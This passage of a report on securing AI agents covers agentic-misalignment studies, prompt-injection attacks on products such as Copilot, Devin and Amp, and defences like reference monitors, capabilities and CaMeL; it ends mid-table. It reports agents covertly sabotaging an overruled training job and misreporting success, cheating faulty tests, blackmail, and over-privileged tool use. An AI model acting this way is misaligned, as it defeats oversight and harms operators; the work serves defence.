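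Anthropic later studied why its models had done this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI characters in the fiction it had learned from. In support of this, a Claude model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

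Anthropic's attempts to train away this misbehaviour show how easily a test score can mislead. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave the assistant's ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well and carried over better to other tests. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports Anthropic's claim that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios resembling the test, still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training.

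Another result gives reason to doubt Sonnet 4.5's perfect score. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that looked for new failures in newer models, mentions this result.

In one scenario, an agent runs training jobs for a team at an AI company. The team wants to remove a model's internal patterns linked to introspection. The agent has objected, and the project lead has overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the job would load any file left in a certain folder without checking it against the approved version. It put a file of zeros there, so the job ran but removed nothing. Gemini then reported success, and disclosed the change only when the lead asked directly whether the run had used the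 approved files.

Checking the file, an ordinary interface repair, would have closed that route. But in other runs Gemini edited the configuration, rewrote production code or made up the measurements the team expected. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. The other 11 models interfered covertly only once in a combined 220 runs, although all of them sometimes blocked or altered the job and told the team. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 12 of its runs that model wrote that it might be in a test. The results therefore show that some current models will secretly override an operator, but operators cannot use them to estimate how often to expect it.

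Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer to make him reconsider rejecting its contribution to a programming library. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to raise their scores. A few incidents cannot establish a rate, but they show that agents can go against their operators' wishes outside invented companies.

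### What insider measures add to a sound API

Even after an operator has repaired the interface, so that deletions wait 48 hours and tokens grant only narrow permissions, insider measures can still help with an agent that uses its remaining permissions badly.

Organisations vet insiders before giving them access. For government staff, this means background checks and, increasingly, continuous review. For a model, the nearest equivalent is a trial on work like the job it will do, and Ozer and Nti's experiment shows why asking the model how it would behave is not enough. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas. But on coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, it broke the specification to pass the faulty test in 103 of 120 attempts. Two Claude models did this in none of their 240 attempts. A work trial can thus reveal differences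 between models that give the same answers to hypothetical questions. But the operator has to repeat the trial after an update, and a model that recognises the trial may behave better in it than on the job.

Each agent needs its own identity so that an investigator can separate the records of its calls from those of its owner and other agents. The PocketOS agent had no identity of its own. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, recommends audit logs but notes that common identity systems, including OAuth, are designed for predictable software acting for a single person or machine.

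A record of an agent's actions has no effect until somebody uses it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of AI agents that could steal from, threaten and attack one another. Signing every action without enforcing any rule left crime at about its earlier level. Once victims could report a crime from anywhere, the signed record proved 92% of the reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. It also mattered who kept the record, because when a dishonest organisation ran the central log, all 55 of its false accusations were counted as proven and none of the 42 complaints against its agents were. Two of the researchers designed the record system under test, and all the agents ran on one company's models, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings.

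*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes that harm can come from a combination of actions that are each authorised. Suppose a support agent may read customer records and post replies on a public forum. If it copies a customer's address into a reply, both calls are within its permissions, and two different companies may run the two APIs, so only a reviewer who sees the whole sequence can spot the leak. People already review colleagues' activity in this way, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that methods designed around human actions may not cope with long tasks shared among several agents.

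Separation of duties means that whoever carries out a sensitive step does not also certify it. In the sabotage scenario, one agent both ran the job and wrote the report on it. People cannot read everything that agents produce, so a second AI could check the first, but Lynch and colleagues found that the checker may share the first agent's objections. They asked models to judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed its operator's instructions in 18 transcripts. The model had refused on ethical grounds in all 18, so the correct answer was always no.

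When the instructions added that a "no" would help train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of its judgements. When they said instead that a "yes" would count against the behaviour in training, it was wrong in 16.7%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 were wrong between 1.1% and 14.4% of the time under the first wording. The transcripts concerned issues that Claude models often treat as morally important, so these results don't rank the models as judges in general. A stricter definition reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, mainly because it then declined to answer in most cases. Still, an operator who wants a second opinion should not get it from the same family of models. Amazon's rule that a peer must review access to production would add little if the peer could be another copy of the agent.

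Revocation means withdrawing an agent's access when it does something disqualifying. Unless the agent has its own token, this can disrupt other work. Cancelling the token that PocketOS's agent had found, for example, would also have stopped the firm's work on its domains. Revocation also takes time. It can interrupt a long series of harmful calls, but it helps against a single destructive call only if the API delays the effect, so this insider measure depends on interface repair.

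### Punishment works differently

Employers also rely on the fear of consequences. A clerk who steals may lose their job, reputation or freedom. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence could deter them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the same doubt about penalties designed for AI, such as disabling an agent or confiscating its assets.

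Others think that deterrence needs less than this. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that agents need only behave in ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes, whether or not they feel fear. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that an AI with property would have something to lose, as a company does. Both arguments are reasonable in principle, but both depend on the agent taking the penalty into account when it chooses what to do, which experiments can test.

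Warnings change some models' behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* repeated the blackmail scenario with three models while varying the stated chance of an audit from zero to 95%. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the chance rose. Telling the models that their behaviour would lead to layoffs or to the shutdown of other agents made no consistent difference. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, a notice that a human auditor would review every change reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol from 97% to 75% and by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43%. DeepSeek and Qwen models barely responded, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time with or without the notice. Across the models in the registered study, the effect was no longer statistically significant after the correction the researchers had planned.

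Penalties did worse than warnings. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, the median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent received 54 of the study's 57 penalties and kept committing crimes. That agent was a hard case because it had been instructed to create conflict, and the runs were short. Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that a penalty may have no effect if it leaves the agent's instructions unchanged. This would also explain why warnings do better, since the model reads a warning before it acts.

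If that is right, operators should spend more effort on instructions than on threats. Ozer and Nti added one sentence telling the models to follow the specification wherever a test contradicted it, and to report the conflict. The models, including those that had ignored the auditor, then cheated in none of 280 attempts. Much of the earlier cheating may have come from uncertainty about which instruction took priority, although the models' reasoning usually showed that they had noticed the conflict.

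Retraining is closer to punishment because it changes later behaviour, but it can also teach the system to evade detection. *Deviant Machines* (2026) draws on cases in which penalising the visible sign of misconduct made that sign less visible, and warns that a penalty in training may teach evasion if it targets the same signal the monitor watches. Shah and colleagues also advise caution about training on a monitor's findings, since the system could learn to hide the behaviour.

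### One model, many copies

Dismissing an employee removes whatever made that person dangerous, but an operator who revokes an agent's token can start another copy of the same model a minute later, with the same instructions and the same tendency to misbehave. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* adds that an agent might clone itself and obtain new credentials to escape a penalty, much as the owners of a failed company start a new one to avoid its debts. That would require a motive and unusual access, so it seems much less likely than an operator restarting a faulty agent without knowing what went wrong.

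A faulty model update can reach every agent that uses it on the same day, whereas a large staff rarely picks up the same bad habit overnight. Revocation may therefore have to cover a combination of model version and instructions as well as a token. The records have to include the model version and instructions, or an investigator could identify the agent that caused the damage but not the other agents likely to repeat it.

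Copies also give an operator an advantage that no employer has with people, because a correction that works can reach every copy at once.

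## The case for enforcing limits between the model and the API

A third approach tries to stop a harmful call before it reaches the API. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere. It proposes that operators treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce their rules in ordinary software around it.

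Operating systems have long let a program request access to any file and refused the request if the rules forbid it, whether the program has a bug, carries a virus or was malicious from the start. The paper applies the same rule to agents. The model may propose any action, and a forbidden action that the software blocks does not count as a security failure.

### The worst case as a model of the caller

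This approach is a caller-based threat model, and the most pessimistic one, because it assumes that the model might send any request it can. If the software lets through only what the policy permits, it will refuse a forbidden request whether the cause is a mistake, overreach, prompt injection or a goal of the agent's own. The paper neither assumes nor rules out that a model has hidden goals.

So the operator does not need to estimate how often a model misbehaves, which the blackmail experiments could not show. The operator also knows more about the agent's task than the API's owner does. PocketOS knew it had given its agent a job in staging, which Railway could not have known.

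The drawback is that a trustworthy agent faces the same restrictions as a dangerous one. Enforcing limits this way makes the caller's motives irrelevant, but its skill still matters because a capable model may find a flaw in the software that confines it. The approach also depends on somebody writing a policy that fits the task.

### One request, step by step

Suppose PocketOS had put such a layer around its agent. The agent would run in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet is a gateway that PocketOS controls. If the model sent a `volumeDelete` request, a reference monitor at the gateway, outside the model, would check it against a policy that PocketOS had written beforehand. If that policy allowed changes to staging services and domains but did not mention deleting volumes, the monitor would refuse the request and return an error to the model. For a request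 that the policy allowed, the gateway could add the token itself, so that the model never held one. The monitor could also check Railway's response for secrets before the model saw it.

This works only if every request goes through the monitor, a requirement known as complete mediation. PocketOS's real agent sent its request with a token it had found, so a monitor attached only to its official tools would have missed the request. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of gap when they tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The access checks were in individual tools, so an agent could still use the command line to make a file change that the file tool had refused.

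The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Here it includes the monitor, the policy, the sandbox and the operating system, but not the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends keeping it small, since each added part could contain a flaw. Li and colleagues use three older criteria for a reference monitor, namely that nobody can bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and someone can verify that it works. They conclude that rules written in a prompt meet none of these criteria. Such rules were the only safeguard against a destructive command from PocketOS's agent.

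A second model could judge whether each request is safe, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers this unsatisfactory as the final check. That model is not guaranteed to apply the policy consistently, and an attacker can also write text aimed at it.

### Eleven attacks

The paper supports its position with eleven published attacks on AI products and lists the security principles each violated. Besides least privilege and complete mediation, these principles cover tamper resistance (whether an attacker could alter the trusted computing base), information flow (whether data reached a place it should not have), and human error (whether the design accounted for people who approve things carelessly or configure them wrongly).

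| Target | What happened | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message with hidden instructions led the assistant to put private data into a link | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin (file access) | A web page led the coding agent to expose its files online | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin (secrets) | Planted text led the agent to send out secrets using its ordinary tools | Least privilege, information flow |
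| Cursor | A planted ticket led the agent to leak credentials | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code | Text hidden in a code file led to a leak through a command that needed no approval | Least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT's memory | A document planted a lasting instruction that leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp | The agent changed the settings that limited its own commands | Tamper resistance, information flow |
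| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to the theft of a user's login token | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Command-line AI tools | Model output contained control codes that the user's terminal carried out | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator | A planted post led the browsing agent to copy personal data to an attacker's page | Information flow, human error |
| Computer-use agents ("AI ClickFix") | A web page led the agent to run a malicious command | Least privilege, information flow, human error |

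The Amp case shows why an agent must not be able to change the policy that limits it. Amp kept its list of commands that could run without approval in a file the agent could edit, so an injected instruction could get the agent to add a command to the list and then run it.

All eleven attacks violated information flow and six violated least privilege. These counts are rough, since the paper's longer descriptions of the ChatGPT memory and Cursor attacks include principles that its summary leaves out. The unanimous result for information flow is also partly due to how the attacks were selected. Ten come from one security blog, Embrace The Red, which is listed among the paper's affiliations, and all eleven start with content written by an attacker. An accident such as the PocketOS deletion would have violated least privilege without sending data anywhere. So the attacks show that familiar principles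 explain how agents fail under injection, but not how much of the harm done by agents these principles would prevent. For several of the attacks, according to the paper, nobody yet knows how to build the recommended defence without making the agent less useful.

### The confused deputy

In most of these attacks, someone got a program to hand over data they couldn't access themselves. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) described the same problem in a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed, and says it happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

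Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded which features of the programming language people used and wrote these statistics to a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. Users could also ask the compiler for debugging output and name the file that should receive it. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

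Both permission checks passed. The user was allowed to run the compiler and choose where its output went, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. But the system never checked whether the user was allowed to write to the billing file.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds each inadequate. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to put output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to that directory, and the compiler's code predated the name SYSX. It could refuse the name BILL, but programmers would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose whether to act on its own permission or the user's. That would have blocked the request for BILL, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of permission.

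The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but it became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. A working agent can become unsafe in the same way when an operator gives it one more tool.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, states the condition formally. A privilege is a pair (o, r), an operation o on a resource r, and Priv(p) is the set of privileges that p holds. A confused deputy exists when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

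1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy holds it;
3. U sends D a request;
4. as a consequence of that request, D carries out (o, r).

At Tymshare, o was writing and r was the billing file. As Gallo notes, Priv(U) has to include what U is entitled to have others do. Otherwise every bank transfer would meet the condition, because customers cannot edit the bank's ledger themselves. The PocketOS deletion does not meet it, because the account's owner had the right to delete the volume and nobody without that right had asked for the deletion. Preventing confused deputies therefore helps against injection and users who exceed their rights, but not against an agent that misjudges a task while working for the rightful owner.

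### How a capability removes the classic case

Hardy's solution is to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it in a particular way. At Tymshare, a file's name and the permission to write to it were separate, so a user could supply the name while the compiler supplied the permission.

Under a capability system, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would have given it another for a file the user could write to. The compiler would have used the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have had no capability for it to pass on. Knowing the file's name would not have helped, so nobody would have had to maintain a list of forbidden names.

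Railway's API followed the older pattern. The token granted permission and the volume ID identified the target, so the token PocketOS had created for domains worked with any volume ID in the account. A capability would have granted access to only one volume.

The protection is weaker over several steps. Gallo points out that a program holding several capabilities may use one unrelated to the request it is working on. For example, a support agent that gained the right to refund order A in one conversation might still hold it in the next, where it gains the right to refund order B. A message in the second conversation could then lead it to refund order A. Gallo proposes carrying the permissions along with the request and never letting them grow. If Cᵢ is the set of privileges available at step i, then Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, and no later step can use a privilege that the original request lacked. This would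 block the refund of order A, but not a planted instruction that stays within the user's own permissions. An instruction that makes an email assistant forward the user's mail to a stranger would pass at every step, because the user is allowed to read and send mail.

### Why language models bring the problem back

The compiler could be confused in one place, the line that opened the output file, and a programmer could repair that line. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no such line to repair.

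SQL is the language that many websites use to query their databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a piece of SQL into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. This works because the database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model receives both in a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter's assistant reads a CV that contains a hidden request to approve the candidate, the request reaches the model in the same form as the recruiter's instructions. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but both methods only make an attack less likely to work.

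David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what a successful attack can achieve. One rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have only the tools a stranger should have. If the remaining risk is too great, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

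Newer models resist prompt injection much better, but nobody can currently rule out a successful injection, and that is enough to support the argument for limits outside the model. The argument does not depend on the forecast that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, which is a judgement.

### Agent frameworks that check the tool but not the call

Many developers build agents with a framework, a ready-made package that connects a model to tools. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three of them, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use. (The "capability gates" of the title are these lists of tools, not capabilities in Hardy's sense.) By default, none checks whether a call is permitted with the values the model has filled in. An agent that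 may issue refunds can therefore choose the amount and the recipient, unless the developer or the payment service checks them.

In a demonstration on a simulated payment system, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output requesting that a merchant's payout account be changed to an attacker's. LangChain made the change. Mellafe Zuvic then placed a reference monitor called ScopeGate in front of the tool. ScopeGate checks whether the policy lists the tool, whether values such as account numbers are on an approved list, whether any amount is within a set limit, and whether the request carries a key that stops it from running twice. It blocks any request that fails a check or causes an error. It blocked the payout change because the attacker's account was not on the approved list.

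A list of approved accounts can catch a payment of an ordinary amount to the wrong account, which interface repair could not. It works only for recipients that somebody can list in advance. The list also has to come from outside the model, because an attacker who had misled the agent about the payment could also mislead it into adding an account to the list.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls by an attacking model that was told why each call was refused and could try again over 40 rounds. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls. The results are encouraging, but the tests were small, and Mellafe Zuvic designed them for his own system. They also exposed an error in an earlier version, which had accepted a payment whose amount was not a number, so even a simple monitor can have flaws, though testers can find and fix them.

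A related experiment measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised call when a planted instruction presented it as part of the user's task. The average was 60.3% for 12 low-cost models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely within both groups, and the full range ran from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The experiment counted attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts, but the results suggest that companies choosing low-cost models for high-volume work most need a check between the model and the API.

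A check on the call alone can also be too crude. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that an instruction to delete a file may be routine cleaning if it comes from the user and an attack if it comes from a web page, even though the resulting calls are identical. Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the check needs a record of who gave whom permission and another of where the content behind the call came from.

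### Information-flow control

Information-flow control records where content came from. The software attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label along as programs use the data, and checks it before the data goes anywhere. *Flowsh* (2026) gives two basic policies for agents. An agent may take a consequential action only if the request and everything that shaped it are trusted. It may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

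When a program combines data labelled ℓ₁ with data labelled ℓ₂, the result gets the label ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, which is at least as strict as either. Trusted text combined with untrusted text becomes untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

Software can track which inputs went into each result of an ordinary program, but a model mixes everything it has read. Nobody can yet reliably tell which parts influenced a given sentence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) therefore cautiously applies the labels of a model's inputs to its response. A single email from a stranger then makes everything the agent writes afterwards untrusted, including a reply to its own manager. After a few hours' work, the labels may block nearly every action the agent could take.

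Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" in teams of agents, without using a real model. Five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls, and the simulation counted the calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had been exposed to it. With four sensitive calls per task, the share of affected calls was about five percentage points higher than in the best possible arrangement when all messages passed through one coordinator, and about three points higher when the agents were connected in a ring. No arrangement stopped the spread, but direct links between agents reduced it, while giving the operator more connections to watch.

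The usual remedy is an authorised exception. Someone may lower the secrecy level of a piece of data, or treat an outside source as trusted for one purpose. Each exception restores some of the agent's usefulness but also gives an attacker another decision to influence.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, avoids part of this problem by never showing untrusted data to the model that makes the plan. It builds on Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to an employee. A privileged model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. An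 interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check each tool call against a policy before making it.

If the notes contain an instruction to email the notes to a stranger, the program won't do it, because it has no step for sending email. The instruction may still distort the summary. It may also affect which of the program's existing branches runs, which researchers call branch steering. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that this two-model design helps with labels, because it keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

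Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent assigns work to others. Planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of attempts without CaMeL and in 0.2% with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models. The success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but even without CaMeL it was only 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable, because the attacks in the test did not adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite other work in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model. But the test cannot show how much protection CaMeL would add for the newest models.

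Enforcing these limits also reduces how many tasks agents complete. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The actions of an agent that operates a computer through its screen are even harder to plan in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that such agents kept at most 57% of their performance under a similar design.

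Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any policy on what the tools may do, so their figures leave out the usefulness lost by enforcing one. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on a set of banking tasks. Those checks are important to the systems position because it assumes nothing about the model. Without them, CaMeL relies on the privileged model to turn the request into a sensible program. If that model wrote a repair program that wrongly deleted a volume, the interpreter would run it. Separating the two models protects against injected text, but only the policy protects against a privileged model that makes a mistake or has a goal of its own.

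Later work has also found ways around the separation. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and included the summary in its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything the coordinator sent as coming from its user, so it followed an instruction planted in the database and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. This is another confused deputy, because the coordinator passed on untrusted text with its own authority. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending instructions and data through separate channels, much as a parameterised query does. No attack in their benchmark then succeeded, but scores on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points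 on average.

Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking of labels. For the first, suppose a program assumes a customer is rich and corrects this only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the correcting step never runs, so CaMeL never marks the answer as secret, and the program can send it out. The second leak occurs because CaMeL tries again after a refusal, and an attacker can learn a little from whether each attempt went through. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked proofs of its security. It withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and was about as useful as CaMeL without its policy checks.

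*CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises the policies as "temporally local". They handle rules about the current call better than rules about a whole sequence of calls, such as a ban on posting publicly after reading customer records.

### Where the Five Eyes guidance stands

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the guidance on AI agents that the NSA helped to publish, takes measures from all three approaches and does not rank them. It comes from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

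Some of its advice would suit any caller, such as safe defaults, ways to reverse an action, and human approval before anyone deletes critical records. Other parts treat the agent as a possible insider. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, warn that models may behave differently under evaluation, and say that an attacker can use a compromised agent "as an insider threat". They also recommend threat modelling before an organisation deploys an agent.

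The third approach offers the most specific technical advice. A central "policy decision point" should check identity and permission for each request while the agent is running, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation checks permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer-support system, and the agent keeps using old approvals to reach account functions that should have required a new check.

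Another scenario meets all four of Gallo's conditions. An organisation gives an agent broad write access to install security updates. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The employee has no right to delete the logs, but the agent does, and the request causes it to delete them.

The guidance is less strict than the systems position about what may serve as a safeguard. It recommends filters that look for injected instructions and a second agent that checks new tasks against the policy, but an attacker may be able to fool both. Both are reasonable extra layers, and the agencies tell organisations not to rely on a single mechanism. But the agencies do not distinguish a check that always applies the same rule from one that usually gives the right answer, so an organisation working through the guidance's long list could adopt only the second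 kind.

The agencies advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems. But they also advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Few would place that limit on ordinary scripts, which run payrolls and delete old backups. The stricter rule makes sense only if an agent is more likely than a script with the same permissions to do something harmful.

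## Does an AI caller behave differently from a script or a person?

Security analysts and engineers disagree about whether AI agents behave differently from other callers. If an agent is just another fallible caller, the repairs that protect a company from a tired engineer or a faulty script will also protect it from an agent. If agents behave differently, API designers need to revise some of their assumptions about callers.

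Railway's account of the PocketOS deletion supports the second view. Abdelwahab thinks the differences Railway lists (speed, more turns, drift from the task and carrying on after a mistake) mean that the assumptions behind the API are "getting stretched". Railway's users also used to be mostly engineers, but many now arrive through an agent and have a much wider range of experience. An agent can therefore send a request on behalf of someone who has never read the API's documentation and could not have written the request alone.

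Engineers often say that people make the same mistakes as AI agents. The Identity Defined Security Alliance, a trade group, argues that the real problem was giving any identity, "human or otherwise", standing permission to delete a volume. In the online discussion *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, one commenter blames most such incidents on negligently granted privileges, but also calls agents "landmines".

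Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* describes a mistake shared by a person and an agent. A developer was using Claude to delete cloud resources with Terraform, a tool that keeps a file listing the resources it manages. Claude unpacked an archive that replaced this file with the one for production, and the developer did not notice. When Claude suggested deleting the resources all at once instead of one by one, the developer agreed and lost the production database. An engineer working alone could have made both errors.

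O'Reilly takes a middle position on PocketOS, arguing that the credentials were too broad whoever used them, but that a person would have made the same mistakes much more slowly and might have noticed partway through. This is plausible, but it is an opinion about one case. Researchers have measured how much authority an agent uses when it has a choice, which is a narrower question.

### Which tool an agent picks when another one fails

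Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it alone. Three were ordinary, and three used more authority than the task needed, for example by acting as an administrator or skipping a validation step. Two models, one of them also among the eleven tested, checked that each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then did the same. An agent that chose a powerful tool therefore did not need it.

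The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call to the same tool would have succeeded. The powerful tools worked on the first call. The agent had five turns.

In one run, a user asked for a student to be enrolled in a biology course. The model, Qwen3-4B, called an ordinary enrolment tool and got a message that the service was temporarily unreachable and that it should retry. Instead of retrying or using either of the two other ordinary tools, it called an administrator's tool that forces an entry past the usual constraints.

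Under this measure, choosing a tool is over-privileged if the agent has not yet ruled out a less privileged tool that would be sufficient. In practice, the researchers counted a task as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool within five turns while at least one ordinary tool was untried.

Qwen3-8B did this in 64.9% of tasks and Llama-3.1-8B in 55.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%. Seven had their highest rates on media tasks, but most models also had high rates on infrastructure tasks, the kind of work PocketOS's agent was doing. Models were more likely to act as an administrator or bypass a check than to extend an action to users or systems outside the task.

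Failures seemed to make the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. These counts are suggestive, but every run included failures, so Yang and colleagues could not compare them with runs in which everything worked.

General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. A method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. A second model became much safer on harmful requests but worse at choosing tools. This makes sense because nobody in these tasks asks for anything harmful, and the agent is authorised to use all six tools. Training aimed at over-privileged choices worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

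### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

Agents may choose over-privileged tools because nobody tells them which tools carry more authority. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this by running the same 544 tasks on eight models. They added a note to each tool's description giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. As a control, they used a note in the same format that gave the tool's typical response time, which is unrelated to privilege. They also tested an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure, with and without the privilege note.

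The first five columns of figures below give the percentage of tasks in which the agent used a powerful tool too early. The last column gives the percentage of tasks it completed without any powerful tool, first with nothing added and then with both the note and the instruction.

| Model | Nothing added | Response-time note | Privilege note | Instruction | Privilege note and instruction | Completed without a powerful tool |
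|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 62.3 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 → 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4 | 64.7 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 11.8 → 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 12.7 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 → 51.8 |
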